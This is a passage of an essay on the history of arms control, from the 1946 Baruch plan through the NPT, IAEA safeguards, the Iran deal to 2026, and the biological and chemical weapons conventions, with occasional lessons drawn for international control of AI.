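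Few broken treaties would be as dangerous as a broken ban on atomic bombs. A country that secretly kept or built bombs after everyone else had destroyed theirs could threaten the rest before they had time to rearm. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the American delegate quoted the commission's finding that a ban alone would not protect the states that complied with it.

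### Who would give up what first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they eventually wanted a ban on atomic weapons and a system of control, but each proposed the order that suited it. The United States wanted the control system in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of it | States ban atomic weapons, and the United States destroys its bombs |
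| Later | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its plants | States agree on inspection and other controls |
| If the plan collapses in between | The United States still has its bombs, and the Soviet Union has opened its territory to foreign geologists | The United States has its plants and know-how but no bombs, and the Soviet Union has admitted nobody |

The American planners knew that the order of steps in their plan protected the United States. Barnard and colleagues assured readers that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the international authority began work. The committee also estimated that early disclosures might save up to a year for a capable rival that would otherwise need five years to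 build a bomb. The Soviet government saw these reassurances as reasons to refuse the plan. Gromyko complained in 1947 that the United States was using continued bomb production to apply political pressure.

The Soviet sequence required as much trust from the United States. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it wanted to keep them to deter Soviet troops in Europe while its own conventional forces demobilised. In exchange, the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb project, would have given a promise that the United States could not check.

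Access was just as difficult, because the authority's geologists would need the right to return to any region whenever new knowledge made another survey worthwhile. Such access would have revealed little that was secret about the main American atomic sites, which the consultants named in their published report, but it could have exposed the Soviet project. Gromyko also objected to the authority itself, which he described in 1948 as "a sort of international trust" under American control. He had some reason to worry, because the Soviet Union could usually count on few votes in the commission and might have been outvoted in the authority as well.

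*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's papers to trace how the Soviet position changed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. By February 1947 Gromyko was willing to let the inspecting body make some decisions by majority vote, but he still wanted the veto to apply to sanctions and the ban to come first.

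### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko had again asked for an early ban that day, but the majority wanted it included in a single treaty on control, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council never approved the plan, which would have removed the veto over punishments for atomic violations.

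Talks continued without result. In 1948 most of the commission's members backed an American proposal to suspend its work, which the Ukrainian delegate denounced in the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. When governments later reached a nuclear agreement, they left most plants under national control and relied on inspectors, an arrangement the consultants had considered hopeless.

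### Could any version have succeeded?

Some accounts treat the consultants' report as an opportunity that Baruch spoiled. The Nuclear Museum calls the report a chance to avoid a nuclear arms race and notes that Baruch then amended the terms, in its introduction to the letter from Acheson that accompanied the report (*Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). A history from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one of his additions as "onerous".

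But Baruch was responsible for only part of what Gromyko attacked. The consultants' plan included or allowed international ownership, a transition in stages and the continued production of American bombs. Dropping the clause on the veto would have met one Soviet objection and left the others.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure of the plans "overdetermined". Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope of agreement it once had. Holloway cautions that the attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks does not show that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin had understood that Truman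 would not give up his.

This is good evidence against success in 1946, though Gromyko was speaking long afterwards and historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The chances of an earlier offer are harder to judge. The physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before the bomb existed and before Stalin had ordered his crash programme. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome.

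### Lessons for a joint AI project

The consultants' argument about expertise applies well to AI. The staff of a joint project would know its methods from daily work, so they could recognise a dangerous new method more easily than visiting evaluators.

Their argument about ownership is harder to apply to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that it is already in use throughout the economy, and that verification looks harder than it was for nuclear technology. AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but so many ordinary businesses use them that owning some cannot be a warning sign. If very large training runs required permits, as MacAskill proposes, a run without one would be a similar but narrower warning sign. Placing facilities in several countries would also protect AI less than nuclear technology, because a thief could get a whole model by copying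 its files, whereas seizing a reactor gives a country only that reactor.

The problem of who moves first may be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little further strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which AI advances would stop adding value. A country that stopped its own work while the leader kept its best models could fall permanently behind. Before joining an agreement, it would want to know when the leader must hand over those models and the chips that run them, and what it could do if the leader stopped partway through the handover.

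## Atoms for Peace, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran deal

After the 1946 plans for international control failed, the United States tried to protect its lead through secrecy. By late 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union also had bombs, so the United States had less of a lead to protect. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed a more limited plan than those of 1946. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. The material they gave up would then be unavailable for weapons. He also saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before states had agreed on worldwide inspection.

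The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) won unanimous approval at the United Nations in October 1956 and began work the next year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its task was to promote nuclear power and discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The bank of nuclear material central to Eisenhower's offer never became significant, because the nuclear powers preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to countries they wanted as friends. The agency received the first fuel for its own uranium bank, in Kazakhstan, only in 2019.

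### The bargain, article by article

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into law. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other parties must not have nuclear weapons. The treaty's main promises are in five articles, which appear on the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* page.

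| Article | Promise | Who owes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them | States without nuclear weapons | The IAEA, through Article III |
| III | To accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, and to export only under safeguards | States without nuclear weapons; exporters | The IAEA |
| IV | To help one another use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes | All parties able to help | Nobody |
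| V | To share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply | Mainly the nuclear-weapon states | Nobody |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | All parties, but mainly the nuclear-weapon states | Nobody, though the parties discuss it every five years |

Article II is a red line and an obligation of result. It covers all nuclear explosives, including those meant for peaceful uses such as digging canals. Article IV is much looser. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that keep the treaty's prohibitions, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, but it sets no amounts or dates. It also leaves open whether the right includes enrichment, as Iran insists it does. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for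 power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so whether the right includes enrichment largely determines how close to a weapon a state can get without breaking the treaty.

A party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A state can therefore accept help with civilian nuclear technology under Article IV for decades, then leave the treaty and keep what it has learned.

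Article V shows the risk of promising a particular technology in a treaty. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. States that gave up nuclear explosives wanted a share of the benefits, and Article V promised them one. The United States ended its programme in the 1970s because its experiments had produced craters and radioactive gas, and it had found no commercial customers. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions before stopping in 1988. Article V was never repealed, but there was no demand for what it offered by 1996, when governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty forbids all nuclear explosions but has yet to take effect.

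### How inspectors count material

Safeguards work much like a bank audit. Each state declares its nuclear material and reports changes, and inspectors compare the reports with measurements. At each plant they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. The agency therefore needs a standard for how much missing material matters and how soon it must notice. It calls the amount that matters a significant quantity, which is roughly what a state might need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the state would have to enrich the material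 further.

The deadlines depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into the core of a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium in used reactor fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year.

Small measurement errors make these goals hard to meet at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1%, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, with a false alarm only 5% of the time, inspectors would need a standard error of about 2.4 kilograms (8 ÷ 3.3). They cannot reach that precision with one stocktake a year, so the agency takes stock more often and adds seals, cameras and continuously running instruments, which anyone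 removing material would also have to get past.

Unlike MIRI's limit on training compute, the significant quantity does not need to be lowered regularly, because a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970. Critics still consider the figure too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Inspectors cannot find a hidden factory by counting declared material. Iraq, a party to the treaty, pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, some of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited to check declared fuel. They learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which a state declares much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors began to investigate a country as a whole, not just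 the material it declared, which brought safeguards closer to what the American consultants of 1946 had thought unavoidable.

### India's test and the limits of a peaceful promise

It is much harder to establish whether sharing technology led countries to show restraint than whether 25 kilograms of nuclear material are missing. The most damaging case involved a reactor that Canada helped India build near Bombay in the 1950s. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India promised both suppliers to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither contract gave international inspectors the right to check.

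The reactor produced plutonium, as reactors of this type do. Indian engineers, many of whom had trained in the United States, separated it from the used fuel in their own plant. On 18 May 1974, India used the plutonium in an underground test in the Rajasthan desert, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion.

India had never joined the NPT, so it broke none of the treaty's articles. Canada considered the test a betrayal of the reactor agreement. The Indian government replied that it had kept its word, and it could cite Article V as evidence that the great powers recognised peaceful nuclear explosions. Because the contracts restricted purpose, the supplier and the buyer could describe the purpose of the same device differently. A contract that forbade all nuclear explosives, as Article II does, would have left much less room for argument.

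Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India, which had stayed outside the treaty and kept its bombs, could now buy reactors and fuel abroad. This weakened the bargain for the countries that had given up weapons to get the same access.

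### What the statistics show

Political scientists have compared many countries to test whether civilian nuclear aid generally spreads weapons, since one case can't settle the question. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, adjusting for differences such as industrial capacity and military conflict. Countries that had received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to obtain a bomb, especially when they faced a serious security threat. He argues that peaceful help trains specialists and provides equipment, which makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a frightened government.

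*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examines help from the IAEA itself, whose technical projects range from cancer treatment to uranium mining. Brown and Kaplow separated out the projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel. They found that states receiving this kind of help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons since 1972. The result is awkward for the agency, which was supposed to make peaceful help safer than the help states gave each other.

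A government already thinking about a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training, so the aid in both studies may be a sign of its interest rather than the cause. Both studies used statistical controls to address this, but no control can fully capture what a government secretly wanted. The sums also seem too small to have done much by themselves. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received about $55 million in IAEA technical help from 1997 to 2007, or roughly $1.25 million per country per year.

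Critics have also questioned how Fuhrmann measured help. An agreement to exchange scientists can count as much as one to build a reactor, and some agreements never led to deliveries. In an exchange of letters in 2010, Matthew Kroenig argued that the danger comes from "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or separating plutonium, more than from civilian cooperation in general. If he is right, states could keep much of the Article IV promise at little risk by refusing to share a short list of technologies.

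*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that between 1954 and 2000, countries that had power reactors or were building them were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all pursued bombs before nuclear power, and Israel and North Korea did so without ever running a power programme. Miller counts five countries that began pursuing weapons after starting a nuclear energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

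He accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a country technically more capable of building a bomb. But the programme also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and gives the country something to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium while seeking American finance for a power reactor. The United States made clear that buying the plant would endanger the finance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.

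These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. For example, India got its plutonium from a research reactor, which Fuhrmann's agreements would cover but Miller's power programmes would not. Together, the studies suggest that power stations running on imported fuel are fairly safe to share if the supplier is willing to stop deliveries, while fuel-cycle expertise and research reactors that make plutonium easily are riskier. This conclusion is tentative because only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued the bomb, so reclassifying two or three of them can change a result.

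The evidence that the treaty restrained states is better than the evidence that aid did. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) adjusted for the fact that states with little interest in nuclear weapons are the most willing to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them. Fuhrmann has therefore found both that civilian aid raises the risk of proliferation and that the NPT lowers it. Without Article IV, fewer states might have joined, since West Germany, Japan and others insisted during the negotiations that the treaty must not hold back their nuclear industries. Sharing nuclear technology may have helped persuade states to sign, even where it did not directly restrain them.

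### Changing the fuel in research reactors

States can also lower the risk of a shared technology by changing its design. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States and the Soviet Union exported dozens of research reactors, and many came to run on uranium enriched to about 90%, which can be used in bombs. Universities and hospitals liked this fuel because it let a small core produce an intense beam of neutrons. But a thief or a government could have made a weapon from the fresh fuel with comparatively little processing.

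In 1978 the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert these reactors to fuel below 20% enrichment, which is impractical for a weapon. The engineers could not simply swap one fuel for the other. If a fuel plate is to hold the same amount of uranium-235, lowering the enrichment from 93% to 19.75% means packing in more uranium overall:

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7 times as much uranium in the same space

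They developed denser fuels, mainly a compound of uranium and silicon, and tested them until regulators accepted them. By the early 2020s, more than 100 reactors and medical isotope plants had converted or closed.

The programme paired this help with a restriction. Under a 1992 American law, the government could export highly enriched fuel only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed, and the operator had to promise to convert once such fuel became available. Operators gave up very little, because they could continue most of their research and American engineers did much of the design work. Inspectors can also check a conversion by measuring the fuel. Conversion has been slowest at the most powerful research reactors, some of which need even denser low-enriched fuels that engineers have taken decades to develop.

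Iran's experience shows that changing a reactor's fuel reduces the danger only if somebody also controls who makes the new fuel. The United States supplied a research reactor to Tehran in 1967, with weapons-grade fuel, and Argentina later converted it to use fuel enriched to just under 20%. When Iran began to enrich uranium to that level in 2010, it said it needed fuel for this reactor. The new fuel was safer for Iran to hold than the original, but making it was still dangerous, because enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

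### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It was the most detailed attempt to combine limits with redesign in a single country. Iran accepted limits on enrichment and agreed to redesign a planned reactor, and in return the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. Iran also reaffirmed the NPT's red line, that it would never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

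| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | About 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% for 15 years | 60% from 2021 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Around 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | 300 kg of gas for 15 years | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, besides less enriched material |
| Installed centrifuges (enrichment machines) | About 19,000 | 6,104 for 10 years | Unknown since the bombing of 2025 |
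| Plutonium from the Arak reactor | About 9 kg a year, by design | About 1 kg a year, by estimates of the new design | None; the reactor never ran |

The deal limited Iran's stock to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. Even with no losses in processing, this is less than a third of the 25 kilograms in one significant quantity. Iran would have had to enrich fresh uranium as well, so American officials estimated that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

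The deal included a positive agreement about the reactor at Arak. The reactor's original design used heavy water and natural uranium, like India's, and would have produced more than one significant quantity of plutonium a year. The other parties agreed to help Iran rebuild the reactor instead of demanding that Iran scrap it. The new design would run at half the power on slightly enriched fuel, so it would make medical isotopes but little plutonium. Iran removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, which inspectors confirmed in January 2016. It also agreed to send the used fuel abroad and not to separate plutonium for 15 years. Iran kept a research reactor that it could present at home as an achievement, and the other parties no longer had to worry much about how Iran might use it.

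Verification under the Iran deal was far stricter than under ordinary safeguards. The Security Council resolution that backed the deal, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments for as long as they lasted. Inspectors monitored uranium mills and centrifuge workshops as well as enrichment plants, so Iran would have needed a secret version of the entire supply chain to cheat. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a formal procedure was supposed to settle the dispute within 24 days.

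The negotiators also solved the veto problem that had occupied Baruch in 1946. If any party complained that Iran was in serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to vote on *continuing* the relief from UN sanctions. Without a successful vote the old sanctions would return, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore them but not to block them.

Iran had no equivalent protection. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He argued that the deal expired too soon and ignored Iran's missiles. European governments stayed in, but their companies mostly left Iran, fearing American penalties. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages. It reached 20% enrichment in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and reached 60%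 that April.

The limits on enrichment proved easy to reverse, since Iran had stored its spare centrifuges and could reinstall them. The redesign of the Arak reactor lasted longer. Iran never restored the original reactor, and the new one was still unfinished when Israel bombed the site in June 2025. This is modest evidence that redesigning hardware lasts longer than capping its use, though Iran may have had no need for plutonium when it could enrich uranium faster.

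Critics saw the deal's expiry dates as its worst flaw, because Iran could have legally expanded enrichment from the mid-2020s. Defenders expected to use the intervening years to negotiate a longer agreement. The deal worked as its drafters intended for almost three years. It collapsed before either side could test its prediction, because the benefits promised to Iran depended on a decision that each new American president could reverse.

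### Iran after the deal

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. After a Security Council vote in September, the American delegate said that the UN sanctions would return unless the council took further action, according to the United Nations. Russia and China then tried and failed to delay the sanctions, which returned that month through the 30-day procedure. Both countries dispute that the sanctions are legally back in force.

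The attacks destroyed much of the equipment and ended the count of material. Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the agency considered verification "long overdue". The agency aims to verify such material every month. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* gives the last known figure as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. This matches the agency's estimate that Iran could make up to ten bombs from the stock if it enriched the uranium further.

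A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Iran threatened to leave the NPT. In June the United States and Iran signed the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (Iran Watch, 2026), which declared an end to the fighting. Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme during talks. Dolzikova, in *The Nuclear Question*, finds this phrase odd, as nobody outside Iran knew what state the programme was in, and the memorandum does not mention systematic inspections. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, warned that using imprecise wording to hide disagreements could make the memorandum fail as its predecessors had. The 2015 deal, by contrast, had specified exact numbers of centrifuges. The memorandum's 60-day deadline for a nuclear agreement passed in August without one, and by November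 the two governments were still arguing about how to start talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that inspectors had entered none of Iran's declared facilities since June, and that Iran had not told the agency exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was (UK government, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). The agency could no longer verify that Iran had not diverted material. The Arms Control Association thought the council unlikely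 to act, given Chinese and Russian opposition.

Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption in inspections reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). He has a point about how the interruption began, since inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants when Israel attacked. But the attack is a weaker excuse for keeping them out more than a year later. The agency sees no current technical or safety reason to exclude them, and its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

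Iran let inspectors count its uranium and was bombed anyway, while North Korea expelled them and now has nuclear weapons. Other governments may conclude that accepting inspections will not protect them from attack, since inspectors can report violations but cannot guarantee the safety of a state that complies.

### The disarmament promise and the 2026 conference

The parties to the NPT, now 191 states, meet every five years or so to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over one regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. This time the dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran had accepted nearly the same words in 2015. According to diplomats quoted by Flatoff and Kimball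 (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Iran now objected to them in a text that no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, while the United States insisted on keeping them.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds a second cause, the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. The drafts support this. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments under Article VI. The official UN summary, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists what was cut or weakened between the first draft and the last, including criticism of growing arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to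 keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, which comes close to the least controversial of the proposed AI red lines, was also removed. Even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute, the conference would have called only for "constructive dialogue".

The nuclear-weapon states can defend their record on Article VI. They hold far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War, and the article requires negotiations that none of them can conduct alone. The United States told the conference that it had proposed talks among all five. China answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its own responsibility onto others. Each can claim to be willing and blame its rivals, which is the usual problem when a treaty requires effort but nobody has the power to judge it. Article VI is also enforced much more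 weakly than Article II. Neglecting it brings only criticism every five years, whereas a state without nuclear weapons that breaks Article II faces inspections, sanctions and perhaps bombing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the treaty regardless. So far the others mostly have, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. In frustration, many of them wrote their own red line, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids the weapons to everyone who joins. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that its members agreed on a declaration at the end of their first review conference. The NPT's members have not managed this since 2010, but agreement was easier for the ban treaty's members because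 no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

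## Weapons bans with and without inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 went further with biological and chemical weapons, respectively, and banned them for every party. Both supplement the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of such weapons in war. The biological treaty has no inspectors, while the chemical treaty has a permanent staff of them. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what inspection adds to a ban, though the two kinds of weapon differ in other ways too.

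### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. This is a red line in the full sense, but what it prohibits depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax if the type and quantity suit vaccine research, protection or other peaceful work, so anyone who found a large stock there would still have to establish what it was for.

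A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council and had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States did not insist on inspections. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his government saw little military use in them.

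The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Staff at a military site called Compound 19 had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true toll remains unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

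American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the defence minister had visited the city, according to the National Security Archive. The evidence was suggestive, but the Soviet Union did not change its account, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was at first inclined to believe it.

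Meselson could not study the outbreak on site until 1992, the year President Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction just before the outbreak. The evidence consisted largely of addresses and weather records, so a team with the right to visit could probably have settled the matter within months instead of 13 years.

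No country has used biological weapons on a large scale since 1975, but the treaty may be only part of the reason. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) suggests other explanations, including deterrence, technical limits and the fact that the weapons can be hard to spread and slow to act.

### The failed protocol of 2001

After the Soviet programme came to light, the parties spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification to the treaty. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some randomly chosen visits, and admit investigators when another party alleged a breach.

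In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendment would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch cheats, who could clean a fermenter or hide a small laboratory, but intrusive enough to expose drug companies' secrets and American defences against germ attacks. That September the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomblet for defensive research. The government considered both projects legal, but a foreign inspector might well have disagreed, which shows how hard it would have been to apply a ban based on purpose.

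The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still have no verification system. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group that has met for four years must send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, and had five negotiating days left after its August session. The group made progress on a body to review new science, but verification is only one of seven subjects it has to cover.

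### What chemical inspectors achieved

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997. Its parties declare their weapons, destroy them under observation and declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, checks these declarations and inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the host can't refuse. To protect unrelated secrets, the host may cover equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter.

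The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved the strongest result of any treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. By July 2023, its parties had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. Russia and the United States had held more than nine tenths of it, and both missed their deadlines by years. Inspectors watched the destruction, so other governments did not have to take either country's word for it.

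However, the inspectors could confirm only what states declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries removed and destroyed. But Syrian forces went on using chlorine, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint UN and OPCW inquiry blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the inquiry's renewal.

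The other parties got around the veto by voting in 2018 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspectors had also been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014. None of this stopped the attacks at the time, but the breach became known without the 13-year delay that followed Sverdlovsk.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, probably in part because a search that found nothing would have helped the suspect. The Russian case showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, and six months later somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack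 and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

### The promises of peaceful cooperation

Both treaties also contain a positive agreement. Article X of the BWC commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and Article XI of the CWC contains a similar commitment for chemistry. Like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, neither specifies how much must be shared or by when.

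The treaties' provisions on sharing have achieved little. The OPCW trains chemists and runs a laboratory and training centre near The Hague, but its budget for such work is small. The BWC has a support office of only a few people and no programme on that scale. Many developing countries complain that exporters hold back equipment the treaties require them to share. The exporters, who coordinate their controls in an informal club called the Australia Group, answer that the treaties also forbid helping anyone to make weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that this was still among the most contested issues at the BWC talks in August 2026.

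There is little evidence that the promised benefits led states to join the bans or comply with them. Syria joined the CWC under threat of attack, and the Soviet Union would not have lost biological equipment by cheating, a loss that might have deterred it. Pairing a ban with a positive agreement requires a benefit that states would be unwilling to lose, and these treaties did not offer one.

### Missiles that can be counted

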